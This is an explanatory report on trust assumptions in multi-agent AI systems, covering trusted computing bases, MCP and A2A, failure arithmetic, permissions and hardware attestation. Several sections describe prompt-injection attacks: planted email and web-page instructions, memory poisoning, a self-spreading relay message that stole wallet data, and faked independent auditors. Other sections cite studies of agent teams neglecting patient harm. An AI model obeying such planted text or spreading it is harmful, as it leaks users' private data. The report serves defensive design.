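# Trust assumptions in multi-agent AI systems and what hardware attestation can do about them

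## What a multi-agent system is made of, and what it means to trust a part of it

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that divide a task among themselves. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model. The model chooses the next action, and the program carries it out by searching a database, sending a message, running code or asking another agent for help. Companies now run many such systems on rented cloud machines, with models, tools and sometimes whole agents from other companies. Whether one of these systems keeps a secret or gives a correct answer then depends on many parts and people behaving as expected. Engineers have proposed hardware attestation, a chip's signed statement of what software is running, as a way to reduce how many of those parts and people must be trusted.

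### Agents, orchestrators and tools

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a working description of an agent as a system that pursues a goal for a user by using external tools. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) divides an agent into five layers. The perception layer takes in user messages, documents, tool responses and messages from other agents. In the planning layer, the model turns these inputs into steps. The memory layer includes the current conversation and stored records of past ones. The action layer calls tools, and the coordination layer deals with other agents, mainly through delegation, which means giving another agent a task and some authority to carry it out.

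*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) includes a coordinator agent written in about thirty lines of code. The program sends the model a block of text containing the user's request, the available tools and the other agents it may call on. The model replies in one of two formats, one for calling a tool and one for messaging an agent. The program calls the tool or messages the agent, adds the answer to the block of text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a stop marker followed by its final answer.

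The model only produces text, and the code around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. A builder can therefore forbid an action in the harness, whatever the model writes. Everything the agent has learned so far sits in the same block of text, no matter who wrote it.

A multi-agent system needs an orchestrator to start the agents, assign their work and pass messages between them. The orchestrator can be a model-driven agent, like the coordinator, or ordinary code, and some systems have both. The difference matters for security because a stranger's text can change what a model decides, while ordinary code, bugs aside, applies the same rules regardless of the text.

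### MCP and A2A

A tool server is a program that offers agents tools, such as file search or database queries. The common standard for connecting agents to tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now hosts it. When the MCP project released the current version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

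Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent. For each tool server, it creates a client that connects only to that server. The host keeps the full conversation, decides on permissions and gives each server only the context it needs. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host enforces this separation, so a host with a bug or careless settings can pass one server's data to another. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that MCP's permission controls depend on disciplined implementation, and that the protocol's guarantees alone do not secure them.

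A2A (Agent2Agent) is the corresponding standard for traffic between agents. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that over 150 organisations back it. An agent publishes an agent card, a structured file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, and gets back status updates and eventually a result. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* gives the example of a car repair shop, where the mechanic agent uses MCP to read fault codes from a scanner and A2A to ask a supplier's agent whether a part is in stock.

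A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the delegating agent gets a card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but learns nothing about the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This probably suits suppliers, who can sell a service without exposing how it works, but it makes it harder for customers to work out whom they are relying on. The parts supplier's agent might consult three further agents, and the repair shop would not learn of them through the protocol.

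### Prompt injection

Language models cannot reliably tell an instruction from text that merely looks like one. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that manages a user's email. A stranger sends a message with hidden instructions to collect the sensitive messages in the inbox and forward them to the stranger, and the agent obeys. Forough and colleagues cite a similar real exploit, EchoLeak, from 2025, in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything.

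In the inbox example, nobody breaks into a machine, and every program is the correct version, unaltered. The attack works because the agent can read text from strangers, reach private data and send messages out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the attack but makes the agent less useful. The planted instruction could just as well arrive in a web page, a tool's response or another agent's message.

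### A compliance application and its owners

Bodea and colleagues use the example of a small financial-compliance application, which is realistic enough to illustrate most of the questions about trust. An enterprise runs two cooperating agents in the cloud. The analyst agent receives sensitive employee data, including private transaction records, and writes summaries. When it needs supporting material, it sends a request to the retrieval agent, which searches the enterprise's own services for auxiliary records and also uses a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulatory knowledge. The analyst agent runs on a third-party language model with an in-house adapter, a small set of additional weights that specialises the model for the enterprise's work.

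| Part | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Employee data, and the requests to the analyst | The enterprise, as user |
| Analyst agent's control logic | The enterprise |
| Adapter | The enterprise |
| Language model | The model provider |
| Retrieval agent's control logic | An agent provider: the enterprise or an outside vendor |
| Internal services that the retrieval agent queries | The enterprise and its administrators |
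| Fraud-scoring service, regulatory database | Tool providers, possibly two different companies |
| Host operating system, network, storage | The cloud operator |
| Processors and graphics chips | The chip makers by design, the cloud operator by possession |

A principal is a party with its own interests and authority. Bodea and colleagues name five kinds: cloud operators, model providers, agent providers, tool providers and users. Their list omits chip makers, who belong on it because the whole design in the paper depends on the chips working correctly. An administrator is any human or agent who can change permissions, code, configuration or keys, and may work for any of these parties.

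The right-hand column is also simplified. The enterprise wrote the analyst's control logic, but the logic runs on the cloud operator's machine. On an ordinary cloud server, an operator who can read and rewrite the machine's memory controls the logic too, regardless of the contract.

### Trusted and trustworthy

"Trusted" has a technical meaning in security engineering that differs from the everyday one. Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, uses the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee who sells key material to a foreign diplomat is trusted, because their position lets them break the security policy, but not trustworthy. Since nobody can promise that a component will never fail, "trustworthy" in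 practice means unlikely to fail.

If the cloud operator's staff can read the machine's memory, the enterprise is trusting the operator with the employee records, whether it wants to or not. Careful hiring and good audits make the operator more trustworthy, but they don't change how much the enterprise has to trust it. Reducing that trust requires changing the system so that the operator would learn nothing even if it misbehaved. Attestation and the protected memory whose contents it reports on attempt to do this.

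A trust assumption is a statement about a component or person that must be true for a stated security property to hold. An example is "The operator's staff do not read this machine's memory." Bodea and colleagues state several of theirs: the protective hardware works correctly, standard cryptography is secure, and attackers do not compromise a component after it has passed its check.

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is the set of components that such assumptions are about. Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, defines it as the hardware and software components that have to work for the system to meet its security specification. If a component is in the TCB, so is everything it depends on. Good design keeps the TCB small. Lampson gives the example of a lift with a simple brake that stops the car if it exceeds a fixed speed. The rest of the control system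 may be very complex, scheduling several cars and answering calls from every floor, but the brake does not depend on any of it, so none of it has to work for the passengers to be safe.

Lampson leaves people out of the trusted computing base (TCB) but insists that some of them must also be trusted, such as the security officers who authorise users and the authorised users themselves, who could give the secret to a newspaper. This separation between people and the TCB is hard to maintain in agent systems, because an agent may do the authorising that an officer used to do. It is more useful to define the TCB as all the hardware, software and people whose failure could break the security property.

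### Trusted for what, and by whom

The lift also shows that a machine's TCB depends on the property in question. The scheduler is in the TCB for the property that the car comes when someone presses the button, but not for the property that the car never falls.

The regulatory database in the compliance application is a harder case. If the enterprise wants correct summaries, the database is trusted, because a false rule in it can produce a wrong summary. If the enterprise wants the employee records to stay secret, the database and everyone able to edit it are also in the TCB, unless something outside the model limits where the analyst can send data. Even if queries to the database contain no employee data, an attacker can use prompt injection by planting a sentence in a database entry. The retrieval agent would pass this sentence to the analyst, and it might contain an instruction to send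 the records to an outside address. If the enterprise wants the summary to arrive by Friday, the cloud operator is trusted however good the memory protection is, since it can switch the machine off. Bodea and colleagues accordingly exclude denial of service from the attacks they defend against.

The list also depends on which party wants the property. The enterprise wants its records hidden from the cloud operator. The model provider may want its weights hidden from the enterprise, which makes the enterprise a possible attacker instead of the protected party. The employees may want their records hidden from certain colleagues whom the enterprise regards as authorised readers. Anderson observes that "security" can mean, to a corporation, being able to monitor all its employees' email and, to the employees, being able to use email without being monitored. No design could satisfy both, and calling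 a system "secure" or "trusted" without naming the property and the party leaves unclear whose interests the system favours.

Delegation adds the question of whose request a component is answering. Lampson addressed this long before language models, using the example of a workstation that reports that Smith wants to read a file of pay rises. If the file system accepted this report on its own, the workstation could act for Smith no matter who was using it. Lampson's solution is for Smith to state that the workstation may act for him, probably for a limited time and perhaps only for some purposes. When the analyst agent asks the retrieval agent for a record, the retrieval agent is in the file system's position. It must establish whose authority the analyst agent is acting under and what that authority covers.

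### The cryptography underneath

A statement like Smith's is useful only if the recipient can tell who made it and that nobody has changed it. A few standard tools let the recipient check both.

A cryptographic hash is a short number, often 256 bits long, that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so it can serve as the file's fingerprint.

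A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The two are mathematically related, but computing the private key from the public one is infeasible. A digital signature is a number that the owner computes from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

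A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. Anyone who accepts the certificate trusts its issuer to have checked this. Often the issuer's own key has a certificate from another issuer, and the chain continues up to a root key that the recipient has decided to trust directly.

These tools establish origin and integrity, but not whether a claim is true. For example, the stable version of A2A added signed agent cards. A valid signature on the retrieval agent's card shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but the agent may still behave differently from what the card describes. If the private key has leaked, the signature is no longer reliable evidence of who issued the card or whether it has been altered.

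Hardware attestation uses the same tools with a key rooted in the chip. It is meant to let a remote party confirm, before sending any sensitive data, that the code it expects is running inside a genuine hardware-protected region of a machine whose firmware and patch level are known to that party.

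## How each added agent changes what must be trusted

The compliance application has only two agents, but keeping its employee records secret already depends on a long list of parts and people. A third agent might add to that list or leave it unchanged, and a well-placed one can make the records safer. The effect depends on what the agent can do and who relies on its output.

### Counting the ways a property can break

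A minimal breaking set is a combination of components whose joint failure would break a property, such as "no outsider learns the employee records", and which contains no smaller combination that would also break it. Reliability engineers call these minimal cut sets. "Failure" here covers a bug, capture by an attacker, and a language model that follows a planted instruction. If the analyst agent can leak the records by itself, it forms a set of one. If a leak also requires a filter on outgoing messages to fail, the analyst and the filter form a set of two. The TCB includes every component that appears in any set, but a flat list of those components doesn't show how many must fail together.

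Suppose each of n agents forms a set of one, and each fails with probability p in a given year, independently of the others. The property holds through the year only if no agent fails, which has probability (1 − p)^n, so it breaks with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table gives the probability of a break for p = 0.01, a value chosen for illustration.

| Agents (n) | Chance that the property breaks | Possible directed channels, n(n − 1) |
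|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 20 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 380 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 2,450 |

The number of channels grows much faster than the number of agents, since each of the n agents may send messages to each of the other n − 1. Every channel can carry planted text, and someone has to decide whether to allow that channel. If all traffic goes through an orchestrator, which counts as one of the n, there are only 2(n − 1) channels, or 8 for five agents and 98 for fifty. The drawback is that the orchestrator is then on every route.

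Suppose three agents each decide whether a transaction is suspicious, and a few lines of ordinary code take the majority answer. No agent can make the result wrong alone, so the breaking sets among the agents are the three possible pairs. The probability that at least two agents fail is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.03% for p = 0.01. A single agent would be wrong 1% of the time, and three agents that could each spoil the answer alone would give a wrong answer about 3% of the time, a hundred times as often as the vote. The code that counts the votes is also a breaking set by itself, but it is short and can't be manipulated by persuasive text.

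### Agents that add nothing to the list, and agents that shorten the odds

An added agent stays out of the TCB if it has no authority over anything the property depends on and nothing relies on its output. For secrecy, the first condition also rules out access to the records, because an agent that can read them may be able to leak them. The second condition requires that no other agent even reads the output, since any text that reaches a language model may act as an instruction.

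Few useful agents pass that test. The alternative is to use controls outside the agent to limit the damage it can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that builders should treat the language model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the surrounding system. If a network rule lets the analyst connect only to the enterprise's own addresses, a misled analyst cannot send records to an outside address. For that kind of leak, the analyst is no longer a set of one but part of a set of two with the network rule.

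Requiring a second agent's approval works the same way. If agent B must approve everything agent A sends, and B fails independently, the chance of a bad message getting out falls from p to p², for example from 1% to 0.01%. But approval reduces only this kind of failure. If the enterprise also needs the message to arrive by Friday, either agent can now block it, so the chance of a late message roughly doubles, to 2%. An approver that reads the records and has its own outside connection could also leak them.

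### Common causes

These calculations all assume that agents fail independently, which they rarely do. Agents often run on the same language model and read the same documents, so one flaw in the model or one sentence planted in a document can make several agents fail at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Even a few shared failures make the vote much less reliable. Suppose each of the three voters fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from a cause that affects all three together. The vote now fails about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as when the voters fail independently, and the shared cause accounts for most of those failures. If the voters only fail together, the vote fails 1% of the time and the two extra agents add no protection. For agents that each form a set of one, shared failures make it less likely that the property breaks. Fifty agents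 that only fail together break it 1% of the time, compared with 39.5% if they fail independently, but the enterprise then loses all fifty at once.

Using voters from different suppliers helps less than one might hope. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried the same six prompts on agents built on 18 language models, to get them to run a harmful command. Seventeen of the 18 models, which came from several competing developers, failed on at least one prompt. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the test counted a model as vulnerable after a single success in up to 18 tries, so this success rate doesn't give p for a current agent. It does suggest that different models can share a weakness.

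Shared input also makes agents choose alike when nobody is attacking. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents split their requests between two resources, and a group finished all its jobs only with the right mix. The agents in a group got either the same number in their prompts or a different number each. With different numbers, 9 of one model's 24 groups finished all their jobs, although the overall share of requests going to each resource hardly changed. This was a scheduling task, so it applies to voting agents only by analogy.

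An attacker can also fake independence. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for human owners. In one test, a single attacker ran three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account contacted a victim agent about the same invented audit and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. Many victims complied and some refused, but Microsoft Research gives no rates. One victim heard from all three accounts within eight seconds, then named five of its private contacts and summarised its conversations with them. Against this attack, a rule that three parties must agree has a breaking set of one rather than three, because one attacker controls all three accounts.

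The cautious assumption is that all the compromised parts are working together for one powerful adversary, which *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes as typical in cybersecurity. Under that assumption, p² is a best case, and to reach it a designer has to give the approver a different model, different input and a different owner.

### The compliance application with five agents

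With two agents and no limit on where the analyst may send data, either agent alone is a breaking set for the secrecy of the records. The analyst can leak them, and the retrieval agent can return text that makes the analyst leak them. At p = 0.01, the chance of a leak is 2.0%. This figure covers only the agents, and the cloud operator and everyone else on the earlier list must still be trusted.

Suppose the enterprise now adds three agents.

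| Agent | What it does | Can it expose the records? |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Reads the records and writes summaries | Only if the release agent fails too |
| Retrieval | Searches for supporting material for the analyst | Only if the release agent fails too |
| Screening (new) | Checks names and transactions against sanctions lists, on an outside vendor's machines | Yes, alone |
| Release (new) | Answers yes or no to each message leaving the enterprise's machines; ordinary code enforces the answer | Only together with the analyst or the retrieval agent |
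| Reporting (new) | Counts finished summaries from a list of timestamps, for a page no agent reads | No |

If each of the five agents could leak the records on its own, the risk would be 4.9%. In this arrangement it is 1.02%, about half the risk with two agents. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the screening agent, which receives the names by design and which the release agent cannot stop from leaking them.

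The release agent is probably the weak point in this arithmetic, because it reads messages that the analyst wrote. A planted sentence that misled the analyst may be repeated in those messages and mislead the release agent too. If the release agent fails in half of the cases where one of the other two has failed, the total goes back up to 2.0%, which is no better than with the original two agents.

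The screening agent differs because the enterprise cannot inspect or repair it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share: one organisation in charge of everything, several under agreed rules, or an open environment with no central authority. At each step, the deploying organisation can apply fewer of the controls itself. Adding the screening agent moves the compliance application from the first arrangement to the second. The enterprise can replace the analyst's language model itself, but it can only ask the vendor to replace the screening agent's.

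### How compromise spreads

The retrieval agent counts as a set of one only if the analyst acts on what it returns. In July 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, which presents a series of working examples of this kind of influence. They use three agents: an orchestrator, an agent that reads web pages and an agent that runs code. When the user asks for a summary of a page, text on the page leads the web agent to hand a task to the code agent, which then runs the attacker's program. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, because the web agent cannot run code itself but can get the code agent to run it.

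Two variations further undermine the simple count. In one, a malicious page leaves a false "user preference" in the web agent's memory, and the attack happens later, when the user asks about a different page. An agent that appears sound may therefore already be compromised. In the other, the builder adds a check on all incoming web content, and the attacker puts the instruction in the web address instead, which the check does not cover. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that these attacks are possible but not how often they work.

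A compromised agent can also compromise others. In another of Microsoft Research's tests, an attacker sent one agent a message presented as a relay game. It told the agent to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send it back, and forward the instructions to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each one gave up its data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, billed to the victims' owners. The attacker never tampered with the channels between the agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds the same pattern in three earlier studies, where the compromised agent relays the attack through its normal messages. In one of them, a doctored image given to one agent spread to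 over a million agents.

Whether an attack keeps growing depends on how many agents each victim contacts and how often those agents follow the malicious message. If each victim forwards the message to three new agents and 40% of them do so, each victim produces 1.2 more on average, and the attack grows until it runs out of targets. If each victim forwards it to only one agent, with a 90% success rate, the message has a 59% chance of getting through five hops.

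Voting is also less useful when compromise can spread between agents. If it always spreads among the three voters, the vote fails whenever any one of them fails. That happens 3% of the time, which is worse than with one agent. Compromise can also spread to an approver from the agents it approves, so an approver should exchange as few messages as possible with them, preferably none in free text.

Caution also spread among agents on Microsoft's platform. One agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and others later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. But only a few agents developed such habits on their own, and a designer could hardly count on that happening.

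### Do agents obey other agents more readily than people?

Lupinacci and colleagues' best-known result suggests that language models are more likely to follow a harmful command when it comes from another agent. Of the 18 models tested, 17 ran the command when a user's prompt asked for it, 15 when it was hidden in a document the agent retrieved, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. But in that last test, the receiving agent's only job was to carry out its partner's instructions, so a model may have complied because of its role and not because another agent was asking.

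Zhu (2026) ran a more controlled test in *SwarmSafe-Delta*. The last agent in a team of four, the executor, had to choose between checking a policy requirement before acting, acting at once, and doing nothing. Zhu generated the other agents' advice once and kept it fixed. The executor received the real advice, neutral filler in the same format, or no message. Across four language models, the executor broke the policy in 21.4% of cases with the real advice, 5.0% with the filler, and 1.0% with no message.

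In a follow-up, Zhu changed only the sender label, and the violation rate fell only from 22.7% to 22.2%. The content of the message mattered far more. The executor broke the policy in 218 of 219 cases when advised to act at once, and in none of 713 cases when advised to check first. One of the four models, Claude Sonnet 5, never gave the bad advice in the follow-up, so the results provide little evidence of how it would have responded to such advice. The tasks were artificial and allowed a single action, but this is the best evidence so far on what influences an agent's response to a message.

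Other studies have mixed results. *PowerBench* (2026) compares identical requests from a human and from a user that introduces itself as an AI agent, and finds that models refuse the agent more often, especially when the request would shift power. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents in a low-status role complied with unsafe requests more often than those in a high-status role. People can also get agents to comply. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes live agents that complied with most requests from people who did not own them, including one that handed over 124 email records.

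Language models tend to follow plausible advice that fits their role, whoever sends it. On balance, there is little evidence that other language models sway them especially easily. Any agent whose advice reaches an agent with authority therefore belongs in a set of one, unless something other than a language model checks the action.

Agents need each other's messages, so cutting them off is not much of a solution. Zhu's executor completed 97% of the harmless versions of its tasks with the advice and 56% without it. On tasks where only another agent knew how to check the requirement, the message raised safe completion from 15% to 89%. Telling the executor to treat advice only as evidence reduced violations by 9 percentage points, but it also reduced successes on the harmless versions by 18 points.

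### Teams that fail without an attacker

So far p has been a fixed number, but being in a team may make an agent less reliable. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them.

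Teams of agents made worse choices for patients than single agents did, and the size of the gap depended heavily on the model. The share of sepsis cases caught fell by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but by only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. Evidently, testing one agent or one task is a poor way to predict how a team will behave.

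Teams tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix the harm when they saw it. These differences statistically account for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender task, where the link could be due to chance. Each coder had a module to finish, and none was responsible for the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

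The experiments also included approval gates, the closest they came to the p² calculation. A reviewer had to accept each coder's work before the coder could finish. The reviewer was a dedicated agent, another coder or the manager, and in some versions was told to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. The reviewers ran on the same model as the coders, so a common cause may be part of the explanation, but the study did not test teams that mixed models.

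Teams did best when the manager wrote a safety specification and one coder was responsible for overall safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. This is a good remedy for neglect, but it creates a security risk because an attacker who compromises that coder can also change any file.

The same trade-off appears when agents serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran 77 scenarios in which several users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either each user had their own agent, or one coordinator served everyone. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Larger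 teams also left more of the work undone, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Separate agents don't necessarily do worse than a single coordinator. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In another environment, where agents placed a group order, they often checked out before reading their messages. When ordinary code blocked checkout until the agent had read them, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the runs were simply retried. A coordinator that holds every user's requests could expose everyone's secrets by itself, and a scheduling score doesn't measure that risk.

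### Can safe agents form an unsafe system?

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. They give four reasons: agents know different things, networks amplify small disturbances, combined systems can acquire aims or abilities that no member has, and shared state both helps agents coordinate and gives attackers a way in.

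A system can break even when no component fails. Every breaking set so far contains at least one failed component, but only because of how the list was drawn up. Suppose that in the two-agent application, the analyst can read the records but has no outside connection, while the retrieval agent can query outside services but cannot read the records. Each is safe alone. Now the analyst asks for background on a suspicious payment and includes the employee's name and the amount, and the retrieval agent passes both to the fraud-scoring company. The records have leaked although both agents did their jobs, so the empty set is a breaking set in the counting model.

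*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a forbidden result requires both reading the records and sending text outside, an agent that can do only one of these can never reach it, but two connected agents with one ability each can. Spera admits that the mathematics is simple and that security researchers have long known about attacks that combine privileges. Of 900 records of tool use from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. This suggests that joint dependencies are common, but it doesn't show whether dangerous ones are. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method.

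The claim is correct if "safe" means safe when tested alone. The model can cover this kind of case if it lists capabilities and channels as well as failures, and includes the previously unstated assumption that the analyst's queries contain no employee data. Safety would also compose if each agent had a guarantee covering every message another agent could send it. Ordinary code with a narrow input format can sometimes meet that standard, but nobody can guarantee this for a language model that reads free text.

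Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue the stronger claim that some joint behaviour is unpredictable from the individual agents, and that agents can hide their coordination in messages that look normal even to someone who reads all of them. No list can include a breaking set that nobody has thought of, so the percentages above are at best lower bounds for a given p. The leak through the fraud-scoring company is at least foreseeable, but anyone who checked the agents one at a time would miss it, because each was running exactly the software it should.

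## How permissions and administrators widen access

The employee records reached the fraud-scoring company because nobody had considered the two agents' permissions together. Keeping the records secret therefore depends on the agents, their permissions, and every person or program that can change those permissions.

### The access matrix

An access matrix, which Lampson introduced in 1971, is a table of who may do what to which object. Each row is a subject, meaning a person or program that can act, and each column is an object, such as a file, a database or another agent. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights over the object. Real systems spread this information across places such as sharing settings on files, roles in a staff directory and the access tokens that agents carry, but an auditor can combine it into one matrix. For the two-agent compliance application, part of that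 matrix might look like this.

| Subject | Employee records | Regulatory database | Retrieval agent | Outside email | Permission settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst agent | read | – | message | send | – |
| Retrieval agent | – | read | – | – | – |
| Database company's editors | – | read, write | – | – | – |
| Enterprise's IT administrator | – | – | – | – | read, write |

Each of the analyst's rights is justified. It reads the records because that is its job, messages the retrieval agent to get supporting material, and sends email because an outside auditor receives the finished summaries. Together, these rights give it the same three abilities that made the inbox attack possible: reading strangers' text, reaching private data and sending messages out. An editor at the database company could plant a sentence that makes the analyst email the employee records to the editor, even though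 the editor has no right to access them.

A reviewer who checks an access matrix one cell at a time will miss dangerous combinations of permissions. An agent with ten permissions has 45 pairs and 120 triples, any of which could be dangerous. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), a proposal for managing the accounts and credentials that software uses, describes how the same problem can arise over time, when a series of properly authorised steps leads to a result that nobody approved.

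Splitting the rights between agents doesn't help if the agents can message each other, as the fraud-scoring leak showed. At worst, an agent's effective permissions include everything that the agents it can message will do on request.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The company running the computer let the compiler write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

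A confused deputy is a program that mistakenly uses one party's authority on behalf of another. The retrieval agent could easily become one. Suppose it has its own login to the enterprise's internal services and can open every department's files because it serves every department. A junior employee asks the analyst about a colleague, the analyst asks the retrieval agent, and the retrieval agent fetches a file that the employee could not have opened. An ordinary question can cause this without any planted text.

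Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names an object and carries the right to use it. A user who wants output written to a certain file must hand over a token for writing to that file, which they can do only if they have one. The equivalent for agents is to send the original requester's authority with each request and have the internal service check that instead of the retrieval agent's own login. Muruaga explains in *Bounded Agents* (2026) that OAuth, an existing family of web standards, can record a chain of parties acting for one another but does not reduce their rights at each step or take account of what an agent has already done.

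Agents are harder to protect than Hardy's compiler, which received the file name through a separate, well-defined input. A language model receives text from every source in one block, so code outside the model has to track whose authority each request carries.

### Least privilege

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The analyst could have access only to the files of employees under review, and only while the review lasts. It could send email only to the auditor's address. The planted sentence would then fail unless the attacker could also read the auditor's mail.

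Applying the principle takes a lot of work, partly because there are so many accounts to review. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that machine identities, which include agents, service accounts and access tokens, outnumber human ones in enterprises by more than 80 to 1. Many machine identities hold standing privileges, which are rights that stay active even when unused. Kurtz and Krawiecka favour just-in-time access, in which a system grants a right for one task and withdraws it afterwards.

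If an agent uses a database for ten minutes six times a day, just-in-time access keeps its permission active for one hour a day instead of 24. That protects well against someone who steals a credential and tries it while the agent is idle. It probably does much less against prompt injection, because the planted text reaches the agent while it is working and its permission is active.

There is also a limit to how precisely anyone can define "what the job requires". A payroll program takes the same steps every month, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a builder who doesn't want it to get stuck will grant more access than it may need. Some jobs do need the dangerous combination. For example, an agent that answers a customer's email about their account has to read text from outside, look at private data and send a reply.

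### Can anyone tell where a right will end up?

So far the matrix has stayed fixed, but administrators can change it, and agents that start other agents and pass rights to them are administrators too. Before approving such a system, the enterprise wants to know whether a particular right, such as reading employee records, could ever reach someone who shouldn't have it.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their model has six basic operations: adding or deleting a right in a cell of the access matrix, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if so, carries out a fixed list of operations. An example is "if agent A owns file F, give agent B the right to read F". A right leaks if a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. The safety question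 is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can leak a given right.

Owners routinely share files, so nearly every useful system leaks in this sense. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman therefore remove the trustworthy subjects from the access matrix before asking whether a right can leak. The answer depends on which subjects someone decided to trust, so even a perfect analysis would start with a list of trusted administrators.

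They proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every matrix and set of commands. The proof makes a matrix imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape. The rights a subject holds over itself record the symbol in that square and, at the machine's current position, the machine's state. An "own" right from each subject to the next keeps the squares in order. Each step of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. If the right being checked stands for the machine's final state, it leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can predict this for every machine.

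Restricting the commands can make the question decidable. The results in the first two rows below come from the 1976 paper, the next two from Harrison and Ruzzo in 1978, and the last from Lipton and Snyder in 1977.

| Restriction | Decidable? | What it would mean for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each command performs only one basic operation | Yes, but possibly very slowly (NP-complete) | A new agent starts with no rights and no link to its creator |
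| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but possibly very slowly (PSPACE-complete) | The list of agents and files is fixed |
| Commands never delete or destroy anything, and each tests only one cell | Yes | Rights are permanent, and no grant depends on two conditions |
| Commands never delete or destroy anything, but may test two cells | No | Permanent rights alone are not enough |
| Rights move only by fixed "take" and "grant" rules | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system | All sharing follows a few simple patterns |

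An orchestrator that starts a sub-agent and gives it access to a folder creates a subject and adds rights, usually in one command. If the rules for doing this can be arbitrary, no checking tool will work in every case. A designer can still make a particular system possible to analyse by choosing simple enough rules, and undecidability is a good reason to do so before the system is running.

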